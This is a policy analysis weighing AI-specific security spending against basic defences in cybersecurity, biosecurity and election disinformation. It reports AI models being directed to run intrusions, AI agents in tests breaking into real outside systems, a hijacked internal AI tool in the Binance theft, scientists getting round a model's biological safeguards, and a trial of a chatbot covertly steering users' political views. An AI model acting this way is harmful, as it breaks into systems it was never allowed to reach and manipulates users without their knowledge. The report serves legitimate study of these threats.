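AI models now find software flaws in large numbers. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and at first gave it only to chosen organisations, including Verizon, to find flaws in their own systems. Verizon's analysts then revised their Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) to tell readers to prepare for a large number of patches. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) warns that the burden could become unmanageable if AI finds flaws faster than organisations fix them, though Tenable sells the sort of tool it recommends as an answer. *Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit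 that publishes a widely used list of basic security controls, makes a similar point. Reports of flaws are multiplying while the capacity to fix them is flat. Even worthless reports take time to reject, and the backlog has already forced some programmes that take reports from outsiders to close, including that of cURL, a data-transfer tool built into much other software.

Attackers also move faster once a flaw is public. Verizon's press release says AI is cutting the time defenders have "from months to mere hours", but the report's summary of key findings gives no such figure. The interval was shrinking long before AI could have contributed much. *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, puts the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack at 63 days for flaws exploited in 2018 and 2019, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and five days for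 2023, when language models were still poor at this kind of work. AI may well have removed the last few days since then.

Verizon's data give a rough estimate of how much those days matter. In good years and bad, organisations leave 60 to 70 per cent of known-exploited flaws open a week after detecting them. If attackers who used to need a week now need an hour, they can also exploit the 30 to 40 per cent that organisations would have closed in time. That would raise the number of openings by 43 to 67 per cent. The loss falls mostly on organisations that patch quickly, since the slow ones were already exposed.

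The strongest evidence concerns intrusions that AI carried out. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a state-sponsored spying campaign in which the attackers had set up Claude to do most of the work, from looking for weak points to deciding which data to take. According to Guru and colleagues, the campaign compromised government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. Guru and colleagues also scored 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 by how much risk the AI's help had created. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that year to 56 per cent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Fewer than 1 per cent of the overlapping set of accounts in Verizon's report rated high or critical, so most of the shift must have been from low to medium. Only 6.5 per cent of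 the accounts used a model to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into real outside systems during tests, with no criminal directing them. Anthropic's review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), found that a misconfiguration had connected its models to the internet while they were told they were in a simulation. These incidents show what the models can do against ordinary companies' defences, which matters more for forecasting than the behaviour of the amateurs behind most of the banned accounts.

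### Warnings from people who run defences

Officials who have seen this evidence still worry about neglect of the basics. At a Washington conference in September 2026, Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director in the FBI's cyber division, said that defenders can stop attacks over the next 18 months with the same measures that would have stopped yesterday's. These include managing who can log in to what, monitoring the network's edge and using strong multi-factor login (Geller, 2026, *Don’t let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn*).

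In November 2026, after several days of grounded flights, a worldwide Outlook failure and bank slowdowns, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that building systems that survive failure was "perhaps forgotten" amid online talk of a "vulnpocalypse" of AI-found flaws (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*). Investigators had found no sign of an attack in the flight stoppage. Andersen says the cause matters less than the outcome, because a backup system would have been as useful there as against a hacker.

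Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, quoted in Johnson (2026), *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, accepts that AI poses real new threats but complains that people use cybersecurity as an excuse for arguments about AI doom when businesses should be hardening their systems. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to a warning by Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within a year. He said it was "not a credible warning" because it did not explain how the agents would do it or escape the police. Both remarks are about attention, and neither man offered a case in which money for basic defences had gone to an AI project instead. Funders can also ask how a predicted attack would work, as Martin did, because a threat described step by step can be matched to the defence that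 would block one of the steps.

### What the basics prevent, and what they cost

Multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, has the best evidence. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Romero and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) studied business accounts that showed suspicious activity and estimated that multi-factor login cut the risk of compromise by 99.2 per cent overall and by 98.6 per cent where the password had already leaked. *How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking* (Thomas and Moscicki at Google, 2019) found that a code sent by text message stopped 96 per cent of bulk phishing but only 76 per cent of targeted attacks, while physical security keys stopped every attack in the study.

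Multi-factor login is also cheap. A basic security key sells for around $25, so two each for 1,000 employees cost about $50,000. IBM's yearly study puts the average breach at roughly $6 million, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, so the keys would more than cover their price if they lowered the chance of a breach by one percentage point. This somewhat overstates the return, because IBM's average comes from organisations large enough to lose thousands of records, and staff time for setting up keys and helping people who lose them can exceed the purchase price. Still, 37 per cent of organisations in one of Verizon's datasets had a cloud administrator account with multi-factor login switched off.

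Callers can get around login protections by persuading a help desk to reset somebody's login, so the help desk needs a firm rule for verifying identity. Such a rule causes little more than annoyance.

The insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' security questionnaires with their claims in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023). Clients who patched serious flaws within seven days were about half as likely to suffer a cyber incident, but only 24 per cent did so. Well-run companies being better at everything probably explains some of the difference in incidents. Patches are usually free, and the cost lies in testing them and taking systems offline. Organisations can greatly reduce that cost by choosing the right flaws to fix. The typical organisation faced only 16 flaws from CISA's list in 2025, though on many machines each, and Verizon's analysts found that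 the chance of a flaw being attacked again halves within 30 days of the last attack. Recent exploitation is therefore a better guide to what to fix first than a flaw's age.

Patching also has limits. According to jcmunera's account of the report's review of the year, attackers exploited 29 per cent of the listed flaws before anyone had disclosed them. If breaches were spread evenly across the flaws, perfect patching could have closed the way in for about 22 per cent of breaches, rather than 31 per cent.

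Backups don't prevent break-ins, but they reduce the cost of recovering from one. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, figured in 48 per cent of the breaches, and 69 per cent of its victims refused to pay. Sophos, a security company, surveyed nearly 3,000 organisations hit by ransomware for *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes* (2024). The median recovery cost was $375,000 where the backups survived and $3 million where attackers had compromised them. An intruder who reaches the backups has usually reached much else, so backups alone do not account for the whole gap. The main expenses of maintaining backups are keeping a copy offline and practising restoring it once a year.

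These three measures overlap, so adding up their savings would count some of them twice. A stolen password often leads to ransomware, and either a second login factor or a good backup might prevent most of the victim's loss.

The late Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, thought much defensive spending was misdirected for a different reason. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2012) added up what online crime takes from victims and what society spends on avoiding it. The botnet behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion. They concluded that countries should spend less on defences such as antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching the criminals, because a few gangs were behind many of the incidents. Anderson and colleagues repeated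 the exercise in 2019 and reached broadly the same conclusion.

This argument complicates the choice between AI projects and the basics, because it implies that extra money may do more good if spent on policing than on either. But it was aimed mainly at mass-market products, and multi-factor login looks like much better value than the antivirus software of 2012. It is also weaker for attacks by states, whose hackers police cannot easily arrest.

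### Testing the label on the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The next day, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, reported one commentator's view that the theft signalled a wave of AI attacks. Binance had not yet explained how the theft happened. On the morning of 3 November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quoted Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, as saying that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". The article also predicted that the breach would unlock emergency security budgets.

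Binance published its account that day. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises five months of preparation:

| Date | What the attackers did | Part played by AI | A general measure that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Infected an engineer's computer through a tampered developer tool he found with a search engine | None reported | An approved list of software; Binance did detect this infection and replaced the machine |
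| September | Posed as a recruiter and sent a second engineer a coding test containing malware | None reported | A rule against running outsiders' code on work computers |
| 20 October | Used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over two wallet developers' systems | Hijacked one of Binance's own tools | Tight limits on what any internal tool may reach |
| 29 October | Used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that approves payments | None reported | A second person's approval, and a cap on what can leave within minutes |

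The last column is a judgement made in hindsight, and attackers this patient might have found another route. The FBI blamed a North Korean group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), but North Korea denies it.

Only the third step is new, and the other three would have looked much the same ten years ago. The attackers may have used AI in ways Binance could not see, to write the recruiter's messages or fake the video call with a supposed chief executive, but there is no evidence that they did. Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, argued that the new element was the victim's AI, and that the attackers did not need any. It isn't clear how much the tool mattered, since intruders who had an engineer's computer and nine days to work might have reached the wallet developers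 without it.

Under a rule like the FBI's for fraud complaints, the whole $6.3 billion would count as AI-related because of one hijacked tool used at one stage of the attack. That amount is seven times the AI-labelled losses in all American complaints for 2025 combined. A single case could therefore sharply raise the share of a nation's losses attributed to AI, but it would be weak evidence of how much risk AI adds.

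By 3 November, exchanges and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent, a faster recovery than most fraud victims' losses would suggest. Anderson recommended spending on this kind of response, which works equally well whoever stole the money. Binance also announced more investment in AI-enabled detection and a fund for security research, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*. Only Binance's budget could show whether that money would otherwise have gone into payment approvals.

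### Where AI calls for something new

Software that uses AI to spot intruders, or to test and install patches, can be a general measure because it works just as well against attackers who don't use AI. Verizon's security chief was mostly describing measures of this kind when she told Shepardson that "we need to fight AI with AI". A funder can sort such proposals by asking what each would do against an attacker who had no AI.

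AI makes several basic defences more valuable. If it gives attackers more undisclosed flaws, patching would protect less, and measures that limit the damage afterwards, such as backups and separate networks, would matter more. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* notes that 83 per cent of incidents in which intruders gained higher privileges involved no software flaw, so good control of accounts would still slow down an intruder who got in through an unknown flaw. Taking an unneeded system off the internet is better still, since nobody has to patch it again.

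AI does call for new spending on faster repair. The first-week figures have barely changed despite three years of investment, which suggests that people working through lists cannot go much faster. Patrick Münch of Mondoo, which sells automated repair, told Computer Weekly that 62 per cent of teams still fix flaws manually and 2 per cent have fully automated the work. A government that expects AI to produce many more flaws has a good reason to pay for automation in hospitals and small councils that will never hire enough staff, and for the volunteers who maintain free software and now have to read the reports.

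Two security needs are specific to AI. Providers have to monitor accounts and ban those used for intrusions, because only a model's provider can see this misuse, although attackers can switch to models that anyone can download and run unmonitored. Companies also have to restrict the AI tools they give their staff. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, told Johnson that they can monitor what agents do, limit their permissions and watch for odd behaviour, though this sacrifices some capability and speed. These are old principles applied to a new kind of account, which may have more access than any single employee and will follow instructions from whoever controls the employee's computer.

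## Biological threats: what AI adds, and which defences work against any outbreak

Biological attacks, unlike fraud and break-ins, are too rare for analysts to study by counting them, so researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do with AI help than without it. They usually express it as a ratio. If 5 people in 100 complete a task with only the internet, and 10 in 100 complete it with the internet and a chatbot, the uplift is 2, though 90 in 100 chatbot users still fail. The comparison group needs internet access because any would-be attacker has it too.

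### A trial with 153 beginners

Most public studies of uplift in biology have asked people to write plans or look up information. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest to put people in a laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on the work of making a virus. A random half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the others had the ordinary internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

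Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

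Other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better at growing cells (69 per cent against 55), a difference just short of significance, and got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues later added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated an uplift of about 1.4 on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes things worse) to 2.62. This is evidence against a tenfold uplift for beginners from models of that date, but a twofold uplift remains plausible.

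The trial is a poor guide to later models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. It also left out trained biologists, who can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, and states, which already employ such biologists. It probably overstates what beginners could do in one respect, because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

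AI companies have assessed newer models themselves. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of two risk thresholds, which covers known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

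These judgments are compatible with the trial. Hong and colleagues estimated the average effect of mid-2025 models on beginners, whereas a company choosing safeguards for a model more than a year newer has to consider the most capable person who might misuse it. But the companies are judging their own products. Congress has passed no law giving regulators broad authority over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The same briefing describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said that some working scientists had got round its biological safeguards. Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm. Some of the people who try to get round safeguards are probably doing ordinary research.

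### Skill that instructions do not convey

Sceptics have long argued that lack of information does not hold attackers back. Much laboratory skill is tacit: people learn it by watching and practising, and cannot fully write it down. If so, a chatbot that explains a procedure perfectly may still leave a beginner unable to carry it out. Critics of the alarm over synthetic biology made the same argument in 2014. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, accepts that a model without safeguards could help with some stages of making a weapon, but complains that warnings about AI-assisted bioterrorism always seem to leave out the biggest practical obstacles. He draws on a 2005 study by Milton Leitenberg, who thought earlier assessments had grossly exaggerated how feasible such weapons were.

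The trial gives this argument partial support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show what text can only describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became surer that it would have helped them. But more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Beginners can apparently learn some tacit skills from the internet alone, which is a reason to worry about biology but not specifically about AI.

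Another reply is that machines may take over the handwork. The Congressional Research Service describes autonomous laboratories that run experiments with little or no human involvement, and if these became widely available, manual skill would matter less. The Service also notes that people still have to make and test what an AI model designs, and that the designs may not work. A further reply is that the argument covers only beginners. A trained biologist already has the manual skill and may lack only knowledge from a neighbouring specialty, which a chatbot can often supply. Hong and colleagues did not test that case.

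In The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, Kevin Frazier, a fellow at Texas Law, argues that governments should leave deepfakes to existing law, with modest changes, and concentrate on areas where AI makes new things possible. He puts biological weapons near the top of that list because, he says, AI could let people without significant scientific training make them. He cites no measurements, and the best one available does not support this claim for models of mid-2025. His remedies are less specific to AI than the threat he describes, and include extra capacity for producing vaccines quickly.

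### Which attackers get the attention

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works on biosecurity at a British think tank, argue that there is an opportunity cost within AI safety itself. They write that AI companies and their advisers are "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model", and pay much less attention to states, organised terrorist groups, chemical weapons and explosives. Because making a chemical weapon involves different steps from making a virus, a model that passes a safety test for pandemic risks may still fail one for chemical weapons. They also think a would-be attacker might start with a chemical or explosive plot, so a company watching only for pandemics would miss the early warning.

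The critics point out that some companies publish results on whether their models could help cause a pandemic, but no details on chemical or improvised explosive attacks. The companies' formal policies are broader. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Anthropic's thresholds cover both chemical and biological weapons. However, the policy that Anthropic proposed to governments in June 2026 lists biological weapons among its four risk categories, but not chemical ones. Companies may also have run tests and kept the results private for security reasons. The criticism is therefore plausible as a description of what companies publish, but nobody has shown that money or staff moved from chemical to pandemic work.

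Mauroni's essay quotes Junaid Nabi of RAND, who believes that spending on natural pandemics crowds out defences against deliberate attack, such as tracing where a weapon came from. But Mauroni thinks a natural pandemic is much more likely, and asks how much the government should spend on the remote chance of an AI-assisted attack. There were similar arguments over biodefence spending after 2001.

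### Defences that work against any outbreak

The natural pandemic matters to the arithmetic because some defences against an attack also work against it.

| Measure | Works against natural outbreaks? | Works against attackers without AI? | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards inside AI models | No | No | Developers' staff; refusals that hinder honest research |
| Screening of DNA orders | No | Yes, where the attacker needs synthetic DNA | Checks by suppliers; delays for customers |
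| Early detection of outbreaks | Yes | Yes | Testing and staff in years when nothing happens |
| Protective equipment and cleaner indoor air | Yes, mainly for airborne diseases | Yes | Stocks that expire; ventilation and filters |
| Vaccines | Yes | Yes, once one matches the pathogen | Research, trials and factories on standby |

Cleaner indoor air is the most broadly useful defence, because it slows an airborne disease even before anyone has identified it and also reduces ordinary winter infections. Vaccines give stronger protection but arrive later. The 2022 US biodefence strategy aimed for tests within 30 days of an outbreak and vaccines within 100, so protection before vaccines arrive would depend on detection, masks and ventilation.

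Screening is probably the cheapest of the general measures. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) calls its cost modest, though high enough that some suppliers skip it. Nabi's examples of spending on the other measures include more than $500 million for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's genetic tracking of pathogens and almost $10 billion for expanding the national medical stockpile.

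An invented example shows why the natural risk matters so much. If a pandemic like Covid cost $3 trillion and came once in 50 years, the average would be $60 billion a year. A package of monitoring and cleaner air that cost $1 billion a year and prevented 5 per cent of that harm would return $3 for each dollar spent, even if nobody ever attempted an attack. In the same example, safeguards in AI models cost $50 million a year and prevent a third of the harm from AI-assisted attacks. If such attacks added $3 billion of expected harm a year, the safeguards would return $20 for each dollar. If they added $30 million, the return would be 20 cents. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. A funder can therefore justify the general package, but not the safeguards, without settling how much harm AI adds.

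People who work on AI risk also ask for general measures. The second part of Anthropic's June proposal covers how society can prepare for biological and cyber threats. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on AI and biotechnology, has a chapter each on detection, response and resilience. Its title refers to the idea that an attacker gains less from an outbreak that a country can contain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) lists public health plans under the last of its five pillars of AI policy, but cautions that resilience should not excuse failures to prevent harm earlier. These are recommendations, however, and a better test of the AI label is a general measure that governments adopted under it.

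### DNA-order screening as a test of the label

Suppliers of synthetic DNA can check what a customer has ordered and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. This screening works the same way whoever designed the sequence, so it is not specific to AI. The US has made policy on it through both AI and non-AI channels.

| Date | Step | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Government issues voluntary guidance | None |
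| 13 October 2023 | Government revises the guidance, still voluntary | New laboratory techniques and equipment prompt the change |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden's AI order makes screening a condition of federal research money | Direct |
| April 2024 | White House publishes the detailed framework | Direct |
| May 2025 | President Trump's order on biological research tells agencies to revise or replace it | Minor |
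| July 2025 | The Trump administration's AI Action Plan backs screening | Direct |
| November 2026 | White House issues a stricter policy under the biological research order | One reason among several |

DNA synthesis screening had been voluntary for thirteen years, and the 2023 revision of the guidance did not change that. The Federal Register (2023) notice attributes the revision to advances such as benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. Seventeen days later, the AI order made the guidance a condition of funding. The White House science office set out the details in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024), explaining that the framework "helps manage the risks of AI". The timing is good evidence that the AI label helped, because work on screening was already under way but got its legal force from the AI order.

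That also tied screening to the fate of the AI order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Two months later, in a consultation on the coming AI Action Plan, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked the new administration to preserve the framework. The framework's first stage was due on 26 April 2025 (*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*). On 5 May, the biological research order gave agencies 90 days to revise or replace the framework. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the requirement as countermanded and the future of screening as uncertain.

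The Action Plan did not fix this quickly. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* cites the plan's support for screening as a sign of momentum, but the replacement came 15 months late. In the meantime, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers, scientists and former officials in an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter, describes it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies also have an interest in defences outside their own products.

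The US DNA screening policy of 5 November 2026 is stronger than the one it replaced. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-sciences money must buy from certified suppliers, who have to check orders and customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

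Its reach depends on grant money, which pays for an estimated 75 per cent of American life-sciences research, according to another brief from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to cover every supplier and customer, and both chambers have bipartisan bills. Other countries have further to go. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). AI does make screening harder, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity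 from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that screening systems will themselves need AI to keep up with AI-designed sequences.

It is uncertain how much the AI label contributed to this progress. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attribute the momentum to bipartisan concern about national security, biosecurity incidents and industry support for binding rules. Responsible suppliers have a commercial reason to want such rules because they now compete with firms that skip the checks. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have also been working on screening. The AI order probably brought a binding American rule forward, and support from other sources probably explains why the idea survived the order's repeal.

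Nothing in this history suggests that screening took money from another general measure, but it brought little new money either. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has to write the standards and test the screening systems, but the policy makes this "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford, quoted by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, doubts that the money will come. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins calls screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more resources for vaccines and hospital readiness, whether the next pandemic is natural or man-made. Screening needed an executive order and cost the Treasury almost nothing, while vaccines and hospitals depend on preparedness budgets that Congress has to vote for. The adoption of screening is therefore weak evidence that alarm about AI will lead Congress to fund vaccines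 and hospitals.

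## Disinformation: the share made with AI, and what works against the rest

Nobody counts political disinformation the way the FBI counts fraud, so estimates of AI's part in it rest on collections of examples. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Kapoor and Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reviews all 78 uses of AI that WIRED listed in elections around the world in 2024.

Kapoor and Narayanan called a case deceptive if its makers meant viewers to believe something false. By that test, 39 of the 78 cases were not deceptive. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Four of the other 39 were financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception. They estimated that each deceptive item would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using a video editor or a voice actor. In one of the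 most publicised cases, a recorded call in a clone of President Biden's voice asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A human impersonator could have recorded it about as easily. The communications regulator fined the perpetrator $6 million, and it enforces its rules on such calls whether or not the caller uses AI.

People also deceive voters with "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down speeches, misleading cuts and old footage passed off as new. The News Literacy Project documented false claims about the 2024 American election and found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-made content, so AI's share of the two together was about one in eight.

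These counts omit any fake that nobody caught. The cost estimates are for single items, and while a few hundred dollars is little to spend on one video, making a thousand versions at that price would be expensive. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* criticises both the early panic and the later claim that political misinformation "is not an AI problem", because there is too little data to support either.

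### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Far more AI-made political ads ran in the United States in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising, had found 33 AI-made or AI-enhanced ads by May 2026, with about $20 million spent on them. By 4 September it had found 164, with just under $80 million spent (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By 11 October the count was 220 videos and more than $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 in 2024 (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a final figure of $187 million and reported that 90 per cent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

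AI ads were still a small share of all advertising. Total spending had reached almost $3 billion by 9 August, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026). Senate races alone added about $960 million between 8 September and 11 October, according to the project's *2026 Elections* (2026). Based on these totals, the AI share was at most about 3.5 per cent. *Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop* (Wilkins, 2026) put it at nearly a quarter, which would have required more than $900 million of AI ads. Wesleyan's researchers describe their figure for AI ads as an undercount, since they find the ads through disclaimers, press reports and their coders' own viewing, but it would have to be several times too low to support that claim.

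The dollar figures also overstate AI's role. They are estimates of the money spent on showing each ad, and an ad is included whether AI produced a stock shot of a handshake or an opponent's entire speech. The FBI's count of AI-related fraud losses has the same flaw.

More than 70 per cent of the 220 videos carried no disclosure, but an AI-generated handshake doesn't mislead anyone about anything important, even when it is undisclosed. At the other extreme, an ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed an AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue he never gave. Many cases fall in between. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reports that Republicans used AI to show opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton.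 A group called Citizens for Sanity ran AI ads claiming that Talarico "loves trans children". PolitiFact (2026) traced the phrase to an interview in which he said he loved the trans children who came to lobby at the state capitol. The image was synthetic, but the argument over whether the quotation was fair would have been the same with a real photograph.

Talarico won. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, also notes that Republicans, who bought most of the AI ads, lost heavily up and down the ballot. These results are weak evidence of the ads' effect, because nobody knows how the same races would have gone without them.

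### When cheaper production matters

Simon, Altay and Mercier made the main theoretical case against alarm in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), before any of these elections. They reviewed earlier research, rather than counting deepfakes, to test the common fears that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, higher in quality and better tailored to individual readers.

They argued that demand limits how much misinformation people read. Misinformation is already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user sees very little of it. A small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions seeks it out and reads most of it. If these readers can already find all the false stories they want, producing more with AI cannot add many readers. They also calculated that, because reliable content is so much more common, AI would have to improve the appeal of misleading content 20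 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance toward misleading content.

The argument is weaker where production was never the obstacle. A foreign government that can write all the propaganda it likes but cannot get anyone to read it gains nothing from cheaper writing. It might gain from an AI agent that could strike up thousands of online friendships, or from a chatbot that millions of people already consult. Simon and his co-authors mentioned the possibility of such agents in a footnote and called it entirely speculative. They also noted that models of the time held no direct information about their users, which is no longer true of assistants that remember past conversations. Their evidence came mostly from rich democracies with competitive media.

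The midterm ads fit the older pattern. Republicans told Axios for *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) that AI made ads cheaper and easier to produce, but campaigns still spent $187 million on airtime. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious to limit legal and reputational penalties. It attributes the rarity of deceptive deepfakes to social pressures like these, whereas the usual explanation is cost and distribution. If this is right, weaker penalties could lead to more hidden deception even without better technology.

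### Chatbots that argue

The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from experiments in which people talk with a chatbot. In a 2025 *Science* study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, about 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 different models. The conversations changed people's views, and models trained or instructed to argue with dense factual detail were more persuasive but made more false claims. Personalising the argument helped much less, though in a smaller trial by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 beat human debaters more often when it was given a few facts about its opponent. Also in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* that chatbots arguing for a candidate in American, Canadian and Polish elections shifted voters' views more than video ads usually do.

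All of these studies paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what would happen if a company quietly told its chatbot to steer people during ordinary use. They built their own assistant, let participants get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions. For eight weeks, one version argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Some people with the ordinary version had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

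Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, those shifts equal about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

In the trial, limited reach explains only a small part of the gap. Assignment to the hidden version raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those who heard it. Reaching everyone would therefore have roughly doubled the effect, to only a fifth of the open conversation's. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how little the hidden version said. Its sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing may also explain part of the gap, since the researchers measured the open conversation's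 effect immediately. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14.

Participants given the hidden version were also more likely to say that the assistant was biased and less willing to keep using it. This suggests that a company wanting a larger effect would have to argue more openly and would risk losing customers.

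The trial is not conclusive. Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few Americans have firm opinions, paid people to chat and added features that encouraged talk about the economy, all of which should have made persuasion easier than in real life. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to persuade. Even a one-point shift could decide a close election, though the uncertainty range around that estimate includes zero. People may also come to raise politics more often than they did in late September 2026, when only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

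In a 2025 working paper, Zhongren Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to take part, compared with about $100 by ordinary campaigning. That is a real saving, but much smaller than people often expect from AI. The researchers added that campaigns could expand ordinary methods much more easily than chatbot persuasion.

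### General measures and their evidence

In 2024 Jon Bateman and Dean Jackson reviewed ten ways of fighting disinformation for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in *Countering Disinformation Effectively*. They found none that was well tested, effective and easy to apply on a large scale. This section compares four of the general measures with the main AI-specific ones.

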